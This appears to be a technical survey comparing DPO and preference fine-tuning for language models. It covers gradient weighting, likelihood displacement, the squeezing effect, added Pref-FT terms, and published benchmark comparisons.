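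A consistent preference for short responses suits the averaging argument, because every pair pushes the model in a similar direction. AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback are harder tests, because their labels depend on many qualities at once. DPO still produces a larger gap than Pref-FT on these datasets, which suggests that enough of the difference between preferred and dispreferred responses carries over from one prompt to another for the argument to apply.

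The published curves show that DPO widens the gap more than Pref-FT, but they do little to explain why the difference is so large. For DPO, Tajwar and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. The widening needed to reach a given margin differs by a factor of fifty across that range, so the size of DPO's gap partly reflects the chosen β. They also tried learning rates up to 10⁻⁵ for DPO and up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Pref-FT. A DPO run could therefore widen the gap more because its steps point in a better direction, because it moves further in total, or both. Comparing the gaps at equal KL divergence from the reference model would help to separate these explanations.

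### Why the weight matters

Pref-FT and DPO differ in the weight of a step as well as its direction. The weight determines when the gap starts to widen more slowly.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Judges compare A with B many times and choose A in 80% of cases. Pref-FT trains on A 80% of the time and on B 20% of the time, so the model learns to give A a probability of 80%. The log-probability gap between A and B is then ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

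DPO settles where the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A is 80%, which means a *margin* of 1.39. At that margin, each label for A gets a weight of 0.2 and each label for B gets 0.8. Labels for A are four times as common, so the updates from the two kinds of label cancel. With β = 0.1, the gap must widen by 13.9 nats to reach this margin, and the model then gives A about a million times the probability of B. With β = 1, DPO would stop at the same gap as Pref-FT. A small β can therefore account for a large part of the difference in a long training run, in addition to the better direction of each step.

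Now remove the weight. Rafailov and colleagues included a baseline that does almost exactly this, which they call unlikelihood. It raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second term:

L = −log π(y_w|x) + α log π(y_l|x)

At α = 1 this loss is the negative of the gap, and its gradient on a single pair points in the same direction as DPO's. In the example with two answers, the labels for A push the gap up with a strength of 0.8 and the labels for B push it down with a strength of 0.2. The net push is 0.6 however wide the gap is, so training never stops widening it.

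In practice, this ruined the model on harder tasks. Rafailov and colleagues kept the baseline in their film-review experiment but dropped it from summarisation and dialogue because its responses were generally meaningless. They print two of its Reddit post summaries, both almost entirely the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to unconstrained likelihood minimisation. The log-likelihood of a preferred response can't rise above zero, but that of a dispreferred response has no lower bound, so making y_l less likely always reduces the loss, even after the model has stopped generating anything like it.

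DPO also has no finite stopping point for a pair that judges always label the same way, but the weight on its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, widening the gap by 50 nats gives a margin of 5 and a weight of 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of the starting value. In the simplified model from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, raising the margin on a single pair from 2 to 4 by repeated small steps takes about six times as much training as raising it from 0 to 2.

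The unlikelihood baseline doesn't fully isolate the role of the weight. The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removes everything that ties the model to its starting point. A constant weight with a separate KL penalty might avoid the collapse, but the baseline doesn't test that.

Tajwar and colleagues found the same instability in a toy problem, where a small transformer (0.9 million parameters) generated ten-token sequences and the reward was known exactly. They added an unweighted negative term to best-of-N training, which lowered the log-likelihood of every sampled response except the highest-scoring one. The loss could quickly fall towards minus infinity. To prevent this, they pushed a response's probability down only while it was above a threshold, which is a cruder limit than DPO's gradually falling weight.

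IPO limits the widening more strictly. Its loss gives each pair a weight of 2 × (target − widening), which falls linearly to zero at the target and is negative beyond it, so further steps narrow the gap. Lemma 6.2 assumes non-negative coefficients, so it covers IPO only until a pair reaches its target.

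## Why can the preferred response itself become less likely under DPO?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-likelihoods, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the dispreferred response's log-likelihood falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-likelihood of a dataset's preferred responses while the loss goes down.

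### A step that lowers both likelihoods

For a pair with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (1.2, 0.5), and with η and c both equal to 1, a DPO step adds g_w − g_l = (−0.2, −0.5) to the parameters. The log-likelihood of the preferred response changes by −0.2 nats, and that of the dispreferred one by 1.2 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.49 nats. The gap widens by 0.29 nats even though the preferred response has become less likely.

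From the one-step formula for DPO, the preferred response becomes less likely whenever

g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖²

The preferred response can become less likely only if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is longer. A response tends to have a long gradient if the model predicts it poorly or it contains many tokens. DPO makes the dispreferred response harder to predict, so the condition may become easier to meet as training continues.

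*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the matching condition for the dispreferred response, whose probability falls when g_w · g_l is smaller than ‖g_l‖². Since g_w · g_l can't exceed both ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖², a small DPO step on one pair never makes the preferred response less likely and the dispreferred one more likely at the same time.

### The measured curves under DPO

Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the likelihoods of both the preferred and dispreferred responses throughout training in their AlpacaFarm experiment with Pythia-1.4B. In their UltraFeedback experiment with Mistral-7B, DPO raised the likelihood of the preferred response and lowered that of the dispreferred one. Pref-FT raised both likelihoods in both experiments.

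Tajwar and colleagues think the result on UltraFeedback was different because that dataset's responses differ more in meaning and Mistral-7B has enough capacity to separate them. The two experiments differ in model, dataset and reference model, so they can't show which difference mattered.

The ten-token toy problem from the previous section isolates the amount of data. In this experiment, both responses in each pair came from the reference model. When the dataset was small relative to the model, contrastive training raised the preferred responses and lowered the dispreferred ones. With more prompts, both fell. (The text names IPO as the method here, while the plot's caption names DPO.)

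Some arithmetic suggests why. If both responses in every pair are samples from π_ref, the average change in log-likelihood over all of them is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Splitting this average between the two halves of each pair gives

average change in log π(y_w|x) = ½ × (average widening of the gap) − KL(π_ref ‖ π)

If the gap widens by 6 nats and the KL divergence is 4, the log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 1 nat on average and that of the dispreferred ones by 7. The preferred responses become more likely only if the model can widen the gap a lot without moving far from π_ref. The identity holds for fresh samples, but a model trained on only a few pairs can learn each preferred response individually, and its likelihoods on those pairs can then rise as the gap widens.

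If the reference model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses exactly, their average likelihood is already as high as it can be, so any change lowers it. Tajwar and colleagues credit this result to a later paper by Rafailov and others, and doubt that real reference models meet the condition exactly. But running Pref-FT before DPO brings the reference model closer to meeting it. Ren and Sutherland found that the fall in likelihood under DPO was worse the longer the model had trained on preferred responses beforehand.

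### What the loss leaves unconstrained

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Tajwar and colleagues found that the probability went to responses outside the dataset, and that these responses could be good or bad.

The KL penalty in RLHF covers every possible response, which should limit such shifts, but the DPO loss contains only the responses in the dataset. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) that the same loss can be derived from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only those responses.

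The weaker penalty favours displacement. Let t be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Each response in the dataset adds an amount proportional to t log t to the penalty, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Both ratios can fall that low when the penalty covers only two responses, whereas the ratios for all possible responses can't, because the probabilities must add up to one. Pipano and colleagues show that every optimal solution to the weaker objective leaves each response in the dataset with at most 37% of its original probability. They assume that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, an assumption that is easy to satisfy when the dataset contains two responses per prompt. The proof doesn't establish that training will reach such a solution, only that it has the same DPO loss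 as the intended one.

Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, where t is a response's current probability divided by its original probability. The new function is lowest at t = 1. The resulting loss looks like DPO's, but with β/t in place of β for each response. If the preferred response drops to half its original probability, this coefficient doubles, which is meant to resist a further fall. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

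### Where similar responses send the probability

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement still occurs without limited capacity, many prompts or long responses. They asked the model whether it agrees with a statement, and used single-token responses such as "Yes" or "Never". After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The preferred token still became less likely in every run. For some of the token pairs, the table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

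| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The displacement in the third row is benign, even though the preferred response became much less likely, because lower-case "yes" is as good an answer as "Yes". The displacement in the first row is partly catastrophic because training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

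Their explanation starts from how a language model scores the next token. The model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden embedding with that token's vector, its unembedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This raises the score of any token whose unembedding points in a similar direction.

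Suppose the preferred response is "No", with unembedding (−1, 1), and the dispreferred response is "Never", with unembedding (−1.5, 0.5). "Yes" has unembedding (1, 1), and the first coordinate represents how affirmative a word is. Moving the hidden embedding by the difference between "No" and "Never", (0.5, 0.5), leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 0.5 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities were 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", they become about 74%, 3% and 24%. "Yes" gains because "No" is less negative than "Never", so the difference between them points partly towards "Yes".

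For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response, and H_l the same for the dispreferred one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the condition g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖², but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass.

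They then ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. This ordering held exactly in every model they tested, and AlpacaFarm gave similar results. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the fall.

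These results support Tajwar and colleagues' view that similarity matters, but the relevant similarity is in the model's internal representation and may not show in the wording. Length also matters. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often the longer one, which fits the requirement for a longer gradient. Displacement can't require limited capacity or a large dataset, since it occurred with one prompt and one token. But Razin and colleagues show that extra pairs can make it worse, most obviously when one prompt's preferred response is another's dispreferred one.

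### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found a second cause of displacement, which they call the squeezing effect. It depends on how unlikely the dispreferred response already is. Suppose training penalises one next token, and each token's score can change independently. A gradient step lowers the penalised token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains most. The rest may gain so little that they lose probability when the model converts scores into probabilities that add up to one.

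The table works through a step of size 1 for four possible next tokens.

| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 82% | 61% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Penalising the unlikely token D also lowers the probability of B and C, and A gains everything the three lose. Penalising the likely token A spreads its lost probability over the other three. If the preferred response started with B, penalising D would therefore lower B's probability, while penalising A would raise it.

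DPO also pushes the preferred response up. At the first token where the two responses differ, the model predicts both tokens from the same text. In this simplified model, the rescaling effects of the two pushes cancel exactly at that point, so the preferred token must become more likely. After that, the contexts differ, and the rest of the dispreferred response is only pushed down. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect in real models is more complicated and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

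To test the idea, they ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues or from UltraFeedback, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the preferred and dispreferred responses, rephrasings of each, and several unrelated texts. All of these became less likely. To see where the probability went, they also tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The combined log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. SFT had earlier raised the log-likelihood of the preferred responses from −130 to −90. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern under DPO in their small coding models, where the preferred response and its alternatives became less likely while the model's top choices became more likely.

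The most likely tokens reflect the model's predictions before preference training, and together they don't necessarily make a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on these tokens could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

Their remedy was to run SFT on both the preferred and dispreferred responses first, so that the dispreferred ones were less unlikely when DPO began. Against a model that had SFT on preferred responses only, this model won 47% of comparisons before DPO, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The likelihood of the other responses also fell more slowly during DPO. This is fairly good evidence that squeezing was harming these small models, although the extra SFT data could have helped in other ways.

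Later papers refine the account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses for which the loss is already small. DPO reduces the weight on these pairs, but often not enough to suppress the downward push on the dispreferred response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to prediction errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature. Ren's 2025 thesis extends the analysis to reinforcement learning on fresh samples and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

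The fall may also be concentrated in a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose likelihood drops sharply. If one token goes from 50% to 0.1%, the response's log-likelihood falls by 6.2 nats, enough to cancel a gain of 0.05 nats on each of 124 other tokens. Adding a regularisation term aimed at low-likelihood tokens kept the likelihood of the preferred responses roughly constant throughout DPO.

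The squeezing and similarity explanations predict different results for responses sampled from the model itself. These responses are already fairly likely, so squeezing should be mild at first. But they may also be very similar to each other, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment on refusals, and the similarity explanation then still predicts displacement.

### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from each model and labelled refusals as preferred. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the researchers used a reward model to pick the preferred one.

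DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on new prompts. The preferred refusals had become less likely, and some of their probability had shifted to harmful answers. This is the "No" and "Never" problem on a larger scale, because training on the difference between two refusals does little to reinforce refusing. Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained separately on pairs of two harmful answers.

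The result depended on the training data. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a wider range of models made the preferred responses more likely, and refusal rates didn't collapse. Training on only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also raised refusal rates. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer.

For general instruction following, displacement may often be harmless. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models at these tasks despite the falling likelihoods. A request for a poem or a travel plan has many good answers, so the probability that the preferred response loses can easily go to another good one. Where the lost probability goes matters more in safety training and mathematics, because nearby responses can be dangerous or wrong.

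### Adding a Pref-FT term

A direct way to keep the preferred response from falling is to add the Pref-FT loss to the DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the preferred response and α sets the strength of the added term. In the first section's worked example, DPO gave the same loss, 0.513, to a preferred response at −48 nats and to one at −52. If the response has 40 tokens and α = 1, the combined losses are 1.71 and 1.81, so training now favours the higher likelihood.

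The extra term can make the gap widen more slowly. On the pair that opened this section, adding 0.3 × g_w to the DPO step gives (0.1, −0.5). The preferred response now gains 0.1 nats, the dispreferred one loses 0.13, and the gap widens by 0.23 instead of 0.29. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes the combination as DPO under a constraint on the preferred response's likelihood.

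Pang and colleagues tested the combined loss on the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-Chat. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that didn't. They did much the same for ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows test accuracy after one round of training. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone is the same method as Pref-FT.

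| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Pref-FT | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Pref-FT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the Pref-FT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Plain DPO did worse than Pref-FT on GSM8K and MATH, and on MATH it didn't improve on the untrained model. Running Pref-FT before DPO didn't help on either. The combined loss scored highest on all three benchmarks. With twice as many training pairs on GSM8K, it kept about the same lead, scoring 74.8% against 66.9% for Pref-FT. Three further rounds of training, each with new solutions from the latest model, brought its score to 81.6%.

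On GSM8K, the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected solutions kept widening with or without the added term. Plain DPO made the preferred solutions less likely, especially after Pref-FT, while DPO with the added term made them more likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference in accuracy.

The results on the other two datasets fit this explanation less well. Plain DPO barely raised the likelihood of the preferred solutions on either, yet it beat Pref-FT by 3 points on ARC-Challenge and lost to it by 4.4 on MATH. The likelihood of the preferred response is therefore a poor guide to accuracy by itself. The added term might also help because imitating correct solutions is useful, but running Pref-FT before DPO gave weak results, which suggests that imitation and DPO need to be applied together.

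Pang and colleagues caution that their responses came mostly from the model being trained, and that the term may not be necessary with responses from elsewhere. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the term to repeated rounds of DPO reduced performance in multi-turn mathematical problem-solving. The strongest model in that study had already been through three passes of SFT, and the paper concludes that the term helps when the SFT model is substantially underfitted. Otherwise, the term can narrow the range of responses the model produces, which hurts later rounds that depend on fresh samples.

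Pal and others proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), it adds a factor to the DPO loss that keeps log-likelihoods high when the two responses differ by only a few edits. However, the CHES experiments showed that a small number of edits isn't a reliable sign that a pair will cause displacement.

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared adding a Pref-FT term to the loss with removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar. Adding the term prevented refusal rates from falling, but removing those pairs raised the rates further. The term pushes up the likelihood of the preferred response in every pair, including pairs from which the model learns little about refusing.

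## Does DPO outperform Pref-FT in direct comparisons?

DPO usually outperforms Pref-FT when researchers train both on the same preference pairs. It did better on film reviews, summaries, general instructions and two of three synthetic length tasks, and the two methods tied on the third length task. In the reasoning experiment by Pang and colleagues, however, plain DPO did worse than Pref-FT on two of three benchmarks. Most of the evidence in DPO's favour comes from models released between 2019 and 2023 with at most seven billion parameters, and another model nearly always judged the outputs.

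### The limit of perfect imitation

Even a perfect Pref-FT run can only improve a model so much. A perfect imitator would produce each response as often as that response appears among the preferred ones. If both responses in every pair are independent samples from π_ref, that frequency is

P(preferred response is y) = 2 · π_ref(y|x) · P(y beats another sample from π_ref)

The factor of 2 is there because y can be either of the two samples. The last probability can't exceed 1, so perfect Pref-FT never makes a response more than twice as likely as it was under the reference model.

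If the judge ranks responses consistently, the perfect imitator beats the reference model two thirds of the time. The comparison involves three samples from π_ref, two in the pair and one as the opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best, and the imitator loses only when the opponent is. The imitator's KL divergence from the reference model is ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats. Unreliable labels lower both numbers, to a 58% win rate and 0.04 nats if a quarter of the labels are wrong at random.

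DPO has no such ceiling. Its ideal solution multiplies a response's original probability by exp(r/β)/Z(x), which can be very large when β is small and the response starts out rare. Experiments are needed to show whether real DPO runs make good use of this freedom.

The ceiling applies only when the pairs come from the reference model or one much like it. If the preferred responses come from a stronger model, imitating them can improve the trained model much more.

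### Film reviews, summaries and dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues included Pref-FT (which they call Preferred-FT) in all three experiments of the paper that introduced DPO. In the first, GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, was given the opening of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive of two completions as preferred. The same classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure each method's performance exactly.

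After every 100 training steps, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. The highest rewards a method achieves at each KL divergence form its frontier. Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing final rewards, because a method can often gain reward just by moving further from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward at every KL divergence than Pref-FT, the unlikelihood baseline and PPO, including a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores.

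The 22 runs behind the plot were divided unevenly among the methods. DPO was tested with four values of β, from 0.05 to 5, and unlikelihood with four values of its coefficient. PPO was tested with four target KL divergences, from 3 to 12 nats. The Preferred-FT runs differed only in their random seed. If each of the three PPO variants had four runs, only two were left for Preferred-FT.

More seeds would probably not have changed the result. If the pairs came from the reference model, as in the standard DPO procedure, a model that imitated the preferred responses perfectly would have a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats from the reference model. The smallest KL target used for PPO was more than 15 times as large. Preferred-FT had no setting that could move it into the part of the plot where the other methods got their highest rewards.

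The second experiment used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. PPO's best result was 57%. Preferred-FT, which was a second round of supervised training, did not improve significantly on the SFT model.

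Favourable tuning is unlikely to explain the result, since Rafailov and colleagues did not meaningfully tune β for this task. GPT-4's reliability is a bigger concern. The researchers found that with a simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. For the main results, they used a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise.

They then checked GPT-4 against human judges. The human study left out Preferred-FT but included the SFT model, which Preferred-FT had barely improved on. It compared DPO and the SFT model separately with PPO's best summaries, and the table shows how often each one won.

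| Judge | DPO | SFT model | DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 20 points |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions conciseness | 54% | 32% | 22 points |
| People | 58% | 43% | 15 points |

Human raters gave DPO a 15-point lead over the SFT model, which is substantial but smaller than the lead GPT-4 gave it. The standard error of the human lead is about 5 points, if each of the 272 responses for DPO and 122 for the SFT model counts as an independent judgement. This indirect comparison is the study's closest human evidence on DPO and Preferred-FT.

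In the dialogue experiment, which used Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 compared each method's replies with the preferred replies in the test portion of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the preferred replies. It also did at least as well as a compute-intensive method that drew 128 replies from the Pref-FT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

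This is a hard test for Preferred-FT because it compares the model's replies with the preferred replies it was trained to imitate. A perfect imitator would win 50% of the time. Lower sampling temperatures can raise or lower that rate, because they favour the model's most likely replies over typical ones, but the training itself gives no reason to expect better replies than those in the data.

DPO started from the Preferred-FT model in this experiment, so the result doesn't show what DPO would have achieved without Preferred-FT first. A second phase of Preferred-FT, with as many steps as DPO, would have controlled for the extra training. The comparison with the best of 128 replies makes extra training alone a less likely explanation. It suggests that the Preferred-FT model could already write better replies than it usually did, and that DPO made such replies more common.

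### AlpacaFarm's own results

Dubois and colleagues tested DPO and Binary FeedME, their version of Pref-FT, on general instructions. Both methods started from the same SFT version of LLaMA 7B. Judges compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. In the simulated column of the table, language models imitating human annotators labelled the training data and judged the responses. In the human column, people did both.

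| Method | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT model (starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (Pref-FT) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | not tested |

In simulation, DPO's win rate was 10.2 points higher than Binary FeedME's. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead is roughly four times its own standard error. These errors are about as large as expected from testing on only 805 instructions, and they don't include variation from repeating the training.

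Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation. Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. With labels this noisy, a model that perfectly imitated the preferred responses would beat the SFT model only 58% of the time. Its gain in win rate against Davinci003 could well be smaller, because on some instructions the small model's responses would all win and on others they would all lose. A measured gain of about zero is therefore not very surprising.

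With human labels and judges, Binary FeedME scored 6.4 points below the model it started from, a drop of more than two and a half times the standard error of the difference. In theory, training a model on its own better responses shouldn't make it worse, so the drop probably comes from the details of training or from the judges. The human judges also preferred the SFT model to one trained on five times as many examples, a result that Dubois and colleagues did not take at face value.

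Binary reward conditioning has the same information as DPO but no negative gradient, and it scored lowest of all the methods in the table. The benefit of the dispreferred responses evidently depends on how the loss uses them, and not only on having access to them.

Like Pref-FT, expert iteration trains only on good responses, but it selects them more strictly. It samples many responses to each new instruction and trains on the one that a reward model scores highest. In simulation, it closed about half the gap between Binary FeedME and DPO, so supervised training can improve the model when the selection is strict enough.

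Dubois and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the poor results of Binary FeedME and binary reward conditioning. Neither method fits a separate reward model, and they suggested that fitting one may be important. But DPO doesn't fit one either, and it tied with PPO, which does. In this table, using a negative gradient distinguishes the strong training methods from the weak ones better than fitting a reward model does.

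No human judged DPO in this study, and models that did well with simulated judges didn't always do well with human ones. A PPO model trained on simulated preferences won 43% of comparisons judged by people, slightly less than the SFT model's 44%. When trained on human preferences instead, PPO won 55%. DPO might have gained as much from human preferences, but its 46.8% score came from simulated judges after training on simulated labels.

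Response length may also have contributed. The human and simulated judges both preferred longer responses. The SFT model's responses averaged 278 characters. Picking the best of 16 samples raised this to 570, and PPO raised it further. If DPO had a similar effect, some of its 10-point lead came from writing more. A model that perfectly imitated the preferred responses would have less scope to do this, because its responses would typically be no longer than the preferred ones.

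### Tests with a known reward

Tajwar and colleagues set up smaller problems to find out when a negative gradient helps. The simplest was a bandit problem, in which the model gives one answer and receives one reward. The 0.9-million-parameter transformer from the earlier sections was given a single-token prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 100, and answered with ten tokens. Each token in the answer earned a reward between 0 and 1, and the answer's reward was the average of these.

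They tried two reward functions. With the tokens numbered from 0 to 99, the rewards for a token a were

R₁(a) = exp(−((a − 70)/10)²)

R₂(a) = exp(−((a − 20)/10)²)

so the best token was 70 under R₁ and 20 under R₂. The reference model favoured tokens around 15. From the published formulas, it was about eight times as likely to produce token 20 as token 70. Over ten tokens this compounds. An answer made up entirely of token 20 was about a billion times as likely as one made up entirely of token 70.

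All four methods in the comparison learned from a fixed set of answers, ten per prompt, from the reference model:

- Best-of-N imitated only the highest-scoring answer, which makes it a stricter form of Pref-FT.
- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitated all ten, with much more weight on the better ones.
- IPO, the close relative of DPO, contrasted the better answer with the worse one in each possible pair.
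- The fourth method was best-of-N with an added term that pushed down the other nine answers.

IPO and best-of-N with the negative term produced better models than best-of-N alone or RWR. Having more information doesn't explain IPO's advantage, because RWR also trained on all ten answers and used their exact rewards, whereas IPO used only which answer in a pair was better.

Adding the negative term is the most informative part of the experiment because it changes only one thing. It significantly improved best-of-N under both reward functions and closed most of the gap with IPO. Tajwar and colleagues write in one place that it closed the gap and in another that the method still underperformed. DPO also differs from Pref-FT in using a reference model and β, but this comparison involves neither, so the negative gradient can help without them.

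Tajwar and colleagues also tuned the methods equally. In each bandit experiment, they searched the same ten learning rates and ran every configuration with five random seeds.

The benefit of contrast was smaller under R₂, where good answers were already fairly likely. With one-token answers, best-of-N did better than IPO under R₂. Ten draws from the reference model would usually include a token close to 20, so imitating the best draw was a good strategy. Tajwar and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that maximum likelihood is good enough when there are few possible answers.

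The next experiments used language models, with rewards that depended only on response length. The typical length under the reference model was 203. The three tasks differed in whether the best length was likely under the reference model and whether the preference pairs resembled that model's responses.

| Task | Preferred response | Is the best length likely under π_ref? | Do the pairs resemble π_ref's responses? | Result |
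|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | The one closer to 203 | Yes | Yes | Similar |
| Min Length | The shorter one | No | Yes | DPO better |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | No | No, most are much shorter | DPO better |

DPO beat both RWR and Pref-FT in Min Length and Skew Length, and all three performed similarly in Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues did not test the remaining combination, in which the reference model already favours the best length but the pairs differ from its responses.

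Min Length shows the difference between copying preferred responses and extrapolating from them. Suppose the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 100 and 300 tokens, with an average of 200. The shorter response in each pair then averages about 167 tokens, and a model that imitated these responses perfectly would average the same length. The DPO loss rewards a more general tendency towards short responses, because the shorter response is preferred in every pair. In the actual experiment, DPO reduced the average length to 1.0, the lowest the paper reports for this task.

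This also shows that the length tasks can't measure whether a response is useful. A model that writes one-token responses gets a nearly perfect reward but is useless. DPO's win means that it optimises for the preference signal more strongly than Pref-FT does. Whether people would want that depends on how well the signal represents what they care about.

### Scores from reward models

Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with Pref-FT in full-scale experiments on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. They scored the trained models' responses with a gold reward model, whose scores they treated as the true rewards. On both datasets, DPO raised the average gold reward above the reference model's by more than Pref-FT did. They describe the difference as large, but they show it as curves and give no win rates or tables for this comparison.

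In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the gold reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the trained models' responses. This makes the comparison internally consistent. But if the reward model has a bias, such as favouring long responses, DPO could score well by exploiting that bias more effectively than Pref-FT. Distinguishing this from a real improvement in quality would require an independent judge.

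The UltraFeedback result is harder to attribute to the ceiling on imitation. The preferred responses came from stronger models than the Mistral-7B model being trained, so Pref-FT trained it on better responses than its own samples, but DPO still improved it more.

Tajwar and colleagues searched more widely for good DPO settings than for good Pref-FT settings:

| Method | Learning rates | Other setting | Combinations |
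|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT | 4, up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | None | 4 |
| DPO | 5, up to 10⁻⁵ | 4 values of β | 20 |
| RWR | 5, up to 10⁻⁵ | 4 temperatures | 20 |

A wider search helps in two ways, the simpler of which is luck. If every setting were equally good and the results differed only by random noise, the best of 20 runs would lie about 1.9 standard deviations above the average and the best of 4 about 1.0. DPO would then appear better by 0.9 standard deviations without being better. This could explain a narrow lead, but probably not a large one.

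More importantly, Pref-FT's best learning rate may have been higher than any that Tajwar and colleagues tried. Their tables list the values they searched but don't mark the best one, so a reader can't tell whether Pref-FT was still improving at the top of its range. That range also stopped one value below DPO's, and matching DPO's maximum would have taken only one more run per experiment.

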